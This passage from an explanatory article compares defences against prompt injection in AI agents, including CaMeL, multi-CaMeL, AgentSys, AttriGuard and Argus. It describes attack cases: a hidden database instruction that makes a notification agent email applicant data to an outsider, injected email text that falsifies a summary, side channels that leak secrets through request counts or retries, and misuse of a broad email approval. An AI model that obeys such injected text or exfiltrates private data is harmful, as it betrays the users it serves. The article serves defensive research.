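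One of Dongol's theorems covers a much simpler protection than CaMeL. When the agent first reads outside text, the software permanently removes every tool an injection could use. The agent then passes regardless of its plan, provided that each injection can cause only one tool call and that secret data doesn't affect when the model obeys. If the software removes the tools even slightly later, the agent can fail. However, this protection would also stop the agent from sending Bob the report after reading his email.

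### When one agent instructs another

Companies often divide work among several agents, and protecting each one with CaMeL doesn't protect the group. Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom also worked on CaMeL, built a system in which an orchestrator got data about job applicants from one agent and told a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. They hid an instruction in the applicant database. The orchestrator never followed it, but its program pasted the summary into the message to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request, and its plan included a step that emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

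The researchers' fix, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains data from a tool. They tested it on a version of AgentDojo divided among several agents, with 949 attacked cases for each of five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and zero with multi-CaMeL. The test used the benchmark's fixed attacks and covered only control-flow integrity, because the researchers had set no policies.

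Running CaMeL on each agent stopped the OMNI-LEAK attack in all five trials. The attack depended on making the database agent look up a private table, and that lookup wasn't in the agent's plan.

### What it costs

Papers report two figures for the share of AgentDojo's tasks that CaMeL completed in its designers' own tests. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give 67%, although their reference for CaMeL leads to an unrelated paper. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) gives 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The 67% figure seems to come from the first version of the CaMeL paper, from March 2025, and the 77% figure from a revision that June.

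Later teams measured losses much larger than seven percentage points. When Garby and colleagues ran AgentDojo's banking tasks with GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs with its policies off and only 18 with them on. The policies did improve security. Without them, five attacks succeeded in 622 finished runs on two models, and with them, none succeeded in any finished run. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks on an adapted version of CaMeL succeeded, but that it completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. Both teams were comparing CaMeL with their own systems, and they may have set it up less well than its designers would have.

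Some tasks fail because the privileged model has to plan without seeing the data. If Bob's email says that the address is in an attachment, an ordinary agent can open the attachment, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program allowed for that. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most failures in their tests were of this general kind. The privileged model must also know the format of each tool's output in advance, so the researchers had to add this to the tool descriptions.

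Other tasks fail because a policy forbids what the user asked for. For example, a user may tell the agent to pay a bill using the details in a file. A policy that never lets untrusted text determine a payment will block the payment whether or not the file has been tampered with.

Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, can handle such tasks because its plan can explicitly allow an untrusted value to be used for a particular purpose. With GPT-5.2, it completed 36 of the 48 runs while enforcing its rules. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both by replacing the contents of a file that the user had told the agent to follow when making a payment.

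CaMeL also uses more tokens, which makes it slower and more expensive. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o, it used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent for the median AgentDojo task. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) put the total at about five times. A smaller quarantined model could reduce the cost, since finding an address is easier than writing a program. Willison notes that such a model might run on the user's own computer, so the company that provides the privileged model would not see the contents of the emails.

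CaMeL seems to reduce usefulness less with better models. On industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Again, they had set no policies, so the drop comes only from planning in advance.

That overhead may be higher for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because the plan has to allow for whatever might appear there. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that such plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches in the most developed version, compared with five calls and four branches on AgentDojo. More branches also give an attacker more paths to choose from.

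### False summaries, bad policies and tired users

CaMeL controls actions and doesn't check whether a sentence is true. If the user asks for a summary of Bob's email, injected text can make the quarantined model write that the client has approved the contract. The policies treat displaying text to the user as harmless, so the interpreter will show the summary, and the user may sign something because of it. Tallam and Miller add that a summary could repeat an attacker's instruction to the person reading it. They suggest checking every answer for suspicious content, which would bring back a filter that an attacker can try to fool.

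The policies are another weak point, because somebody has to write and maintain them. A large company may have hundreds of tools, each with its own policy, and Tallam and Miller expect the rules to become inconsistent. Willison wrote that anything requiring users to think about security policies made him "deeply nervous", because he still had trouble with them after two decades in the field.

A CaMeL policy also considers only one action at a time. A security team may need rules that cover several actions, such as requiring approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network, or requiring that every incident ticket is eventually closed. Nikolaou and colleagues built an extension, CaMeLoT, that checks the whole program against such rules before it runs. If the program could break a rule, CaMeLoT gives the privileged model an example of how, so that the model can revise the plan.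 CaMeLoT may reject some safe programs because it simplifies loops, and it checks only the rules that someone has written.

Information can also leak through side channels, which are signals such as the timing or number of actions. Suppose a program fetches a web page once for each unit of a secret number. No request contains the number, but the website's owner can count the requests. Garby and colleagues describe another channel, which exists because CaMeL retries after a failure. Whether a policy blocked a program can reveal one small fact about a secret, and enough attempts could reveal all of it. Multi-CaMeL doesn't retry, so it avoids this leak.

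When a policy refers a decision to the user, security depends on the user's attention. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Willison illustrates it with the example of Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher who fell for a phishing message in 2025 while jet-lagged.

User approvals also need to be specific. Dongol analysed an agent that needs approval for each email but lets any email use that approval. An injected instruction can make the agent use the approval first to email private data to the attacker, leaving the user's own message unsent. Approving the exact recipient and text prevents this, though an attacker who can time the messages may still learn whether the private data matched the approved text. For Bob's report, the agent should ask "Send this report to this address?" rather than "May I send an email?"

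### Simpler rules for designing agents

Many developers don't need anything as complicated as CaMeL. Willison (2025) discusses *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a paper by Luca Beurer-Kellner and ten others from organisations including IBM, ETH Zurich, Google and Microsoft. It describes ways to build agents that deliberately can't carry out arbitrary tasks. The most restricted kind chooses from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results. Others plan before reading anything, or give each document to a separate model that can return only a simple answer. CaMeL, which writes a program, is one of the more flexible designs.

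These patterns work best when the developer knows what the agent is for. An agent with a fixed list of actions could open a new message with the report attached, but the user would have to copy the address from Bob's email, which becomes a serious inconvenience for someone who sends fifty reports a day.

Meta's Rule of Two is simpler still, because a developer can apply it without tracking any data. The task with Bob's email has all three properties the rule restricts (untrusted text, a private report and a message to someone outside), so it would need supervision. CaMeL can be more selective because its policy lets the report go to a trusted contact without approval and stops only for unfamiliar addresses.

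Many useful tasks have all three properties, and the rule offers little help with those beyond requiring supervision. Evoke Security (2025) considers the rule's logic partly faulty and quotes Meta's own warning that the rule "should not be viewed as a finish line".

### AgentSys, AttriGuard and Argus

Several systems from 2026 aim to keep more of an agent's flexibility than CaMeL does. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the agent's working memory. An ordinary agent keeps everything it has read in its input, so it reads an injected instruction again before every later decision. In the paper's tests of undefended agents on four-step tasks, attacks succeeded 61% of the time when the injection arrived in the first step and 15% when it arrived in the second.

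In AgentSys, the main agent starts a separate worker for each tool call. The worker reads the tool's output and returns only the requested values, in a form that ordinary software checks. The main agent never receives the rest, but unlike CaMeL's privileged model, it can use those values to choose its next step. This isolation alone reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.19%, and further checks on the text and on the workers' actions reduced it to 0.78%. The agent completed 64.4% of harmless tasks, slightly more than the 63.5% without protection, perhaps because it read less irrelevant text.

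On another benchmark, 4.25% of attacks still succeeded, and AgentSys doesn't offer CaMeL's guarantee that outside text can't add a step. Checking a value's form can't show whether the value is right. An attacker's address would pass that check as Bob's would, so the other safeguards would have to stop it.

AttriGuard, a system by He and colleagues, tests what caused an action. Whenever the agent proposes a tool call, AttriGuard reruns the step with altered copies of the outside text, which keep the facts but weaken anything that could work as an instruction. If the agent still proposes roughly the same call, AttriGuard allows it. If the call disappears or changes substantially, the outside text probably caused it, so AttriGuard blocks it. An instruction in Bob's email to forward the mailbox should fail this test, because nothing in the user's request would lead the agent to do that.

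In tests by He and colleagues, none of the fixed attacks succeeded against AttriGuard. The defended agent used about twice as many tokens as an undefended one and completed about 3% fewer tasks. The researchers also tried adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knew how the defence worked and could see its responses. These succeeded against AttriGuard 6.6% of the time on Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5% to 82% for the other defences tested this way.

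AttriGuard depends on a model's behaviour, so a better attack might still defeat it. The AttriGuard paper also excludes cases where the user lets outside text fully determine an important detail, which may include a request like "Send the report to the address in Bob's email". If someone has changed the address in the email, the agent will propose the same call in both runs, because it is doing what the user asked. CaMeL's policy could at least detect that the address was unfamiliar.

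Argus works at a lower level, in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs must go through the kernel to open a file, start another program or use the network. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Argus is designed to compare these requests with the task the user gave the agent. If a request doesn't fit the task, Argus stops only the program that made it and notifies the agent, which can try another way to finish its work. Argus can be added to an existing agent on Linux without changing the agent's code.

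Argus would have helped with the Copilot flaw, where injected text made the agent turn off the editor's confirmations. Argus is separate from the editor, so it would still have checked the attacker's command.

In tests with four models, Argus blocked 74.1% of attacks on average, ranging from 61.1% to 100% depending on the model. The agents kept about 97% of their usefulness. Argus has to infer how a request for a file or a connection relates to the user's task, which is often unclear. It can also monitor only the machine it runs on. If an agent sends email through an online service, the kernel detects the same connection to that service whether the message is going to Bob or to a thief.

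### Can better training make the risk tolerable?

CaMeL's designers looked for protection outside the model because they didn't expect training to be enough. Florian Tramèr, one of the designers, says in Schmidt Sciences' *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled* that models have become quite a bit better at telling instructions from data but are "still very, very far from being reliable". Willison argues that a detector that catches 99% of attacks isn't enough, because an attacker's job is to find the other 1%. David C also thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated.

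Fewer people seem to argue publicly that training will solve the problem. In November 2025, a comment on Meta's rule on the security blog mbgsec claimed that some people at Anthropic and OpenAI still said the problem could be fixed. Meta takes a middle position and treats limits on agents as temporary. Its rule applies "until robustness research allows us to reliably detect and refuse prompt injection". Stepankin similarly expects that better models will eventually need fewer confirmations.

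The case for training rests mainly on recent results, such as the 0.21% success rate in OpenAI's own test of GPT-6 Astra and the August test in which no injection worked on Anthropic's newest models. Some risk can be tolerable, as when companies let employees use email although some of them will fall for phishing. An attack that almost never works may also not be worth a criminal's time. Unlike CaMeL, training lets the agent change its plan when it learns something new.

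Tramèr and Willison's side can reply that a model may do well only on attacks like those its developers know. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) provides some evidence for this. None of the older AgentDojo attacks it tested worked on a recent model, even without a defence, but 17.5% of newly written ones did. The reported percentages are all multiples of 2.5, so there may have been only 40 new cases. GPT-5.5 got a perfect score without CaMeL in a test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, but they similarly warn against reading much into it, because stronger adaptive attacks might have succeeded.

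In the same small test, 2.5% of the new attacks succeeded with CaMeL, and the agent completed 27.5% of its tasks. With PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injected text, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 90% of its tasks. PromptArmor is the sensible choice for an agent that sorts newsletters. For an agent that can empty a bank account, a 7.5% attack success rate is far too high, but few people would keep using CaMeL if their agent failed at most of its tasks.

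OpenAI trains its models against injection and also offers Lockdown Mode, which suggests that it doesn't see a need to choose between the two approaches. The argument for limits outside the model seems stronger for payments and other actions that are hard to undo, because a rule that payments may go only to known accounts also covers attacks nobody has tried yet. But rules about actions can't ensure that a summary of Bob's email is accurate, which still depends on how easily the email can fool the model that reads it.
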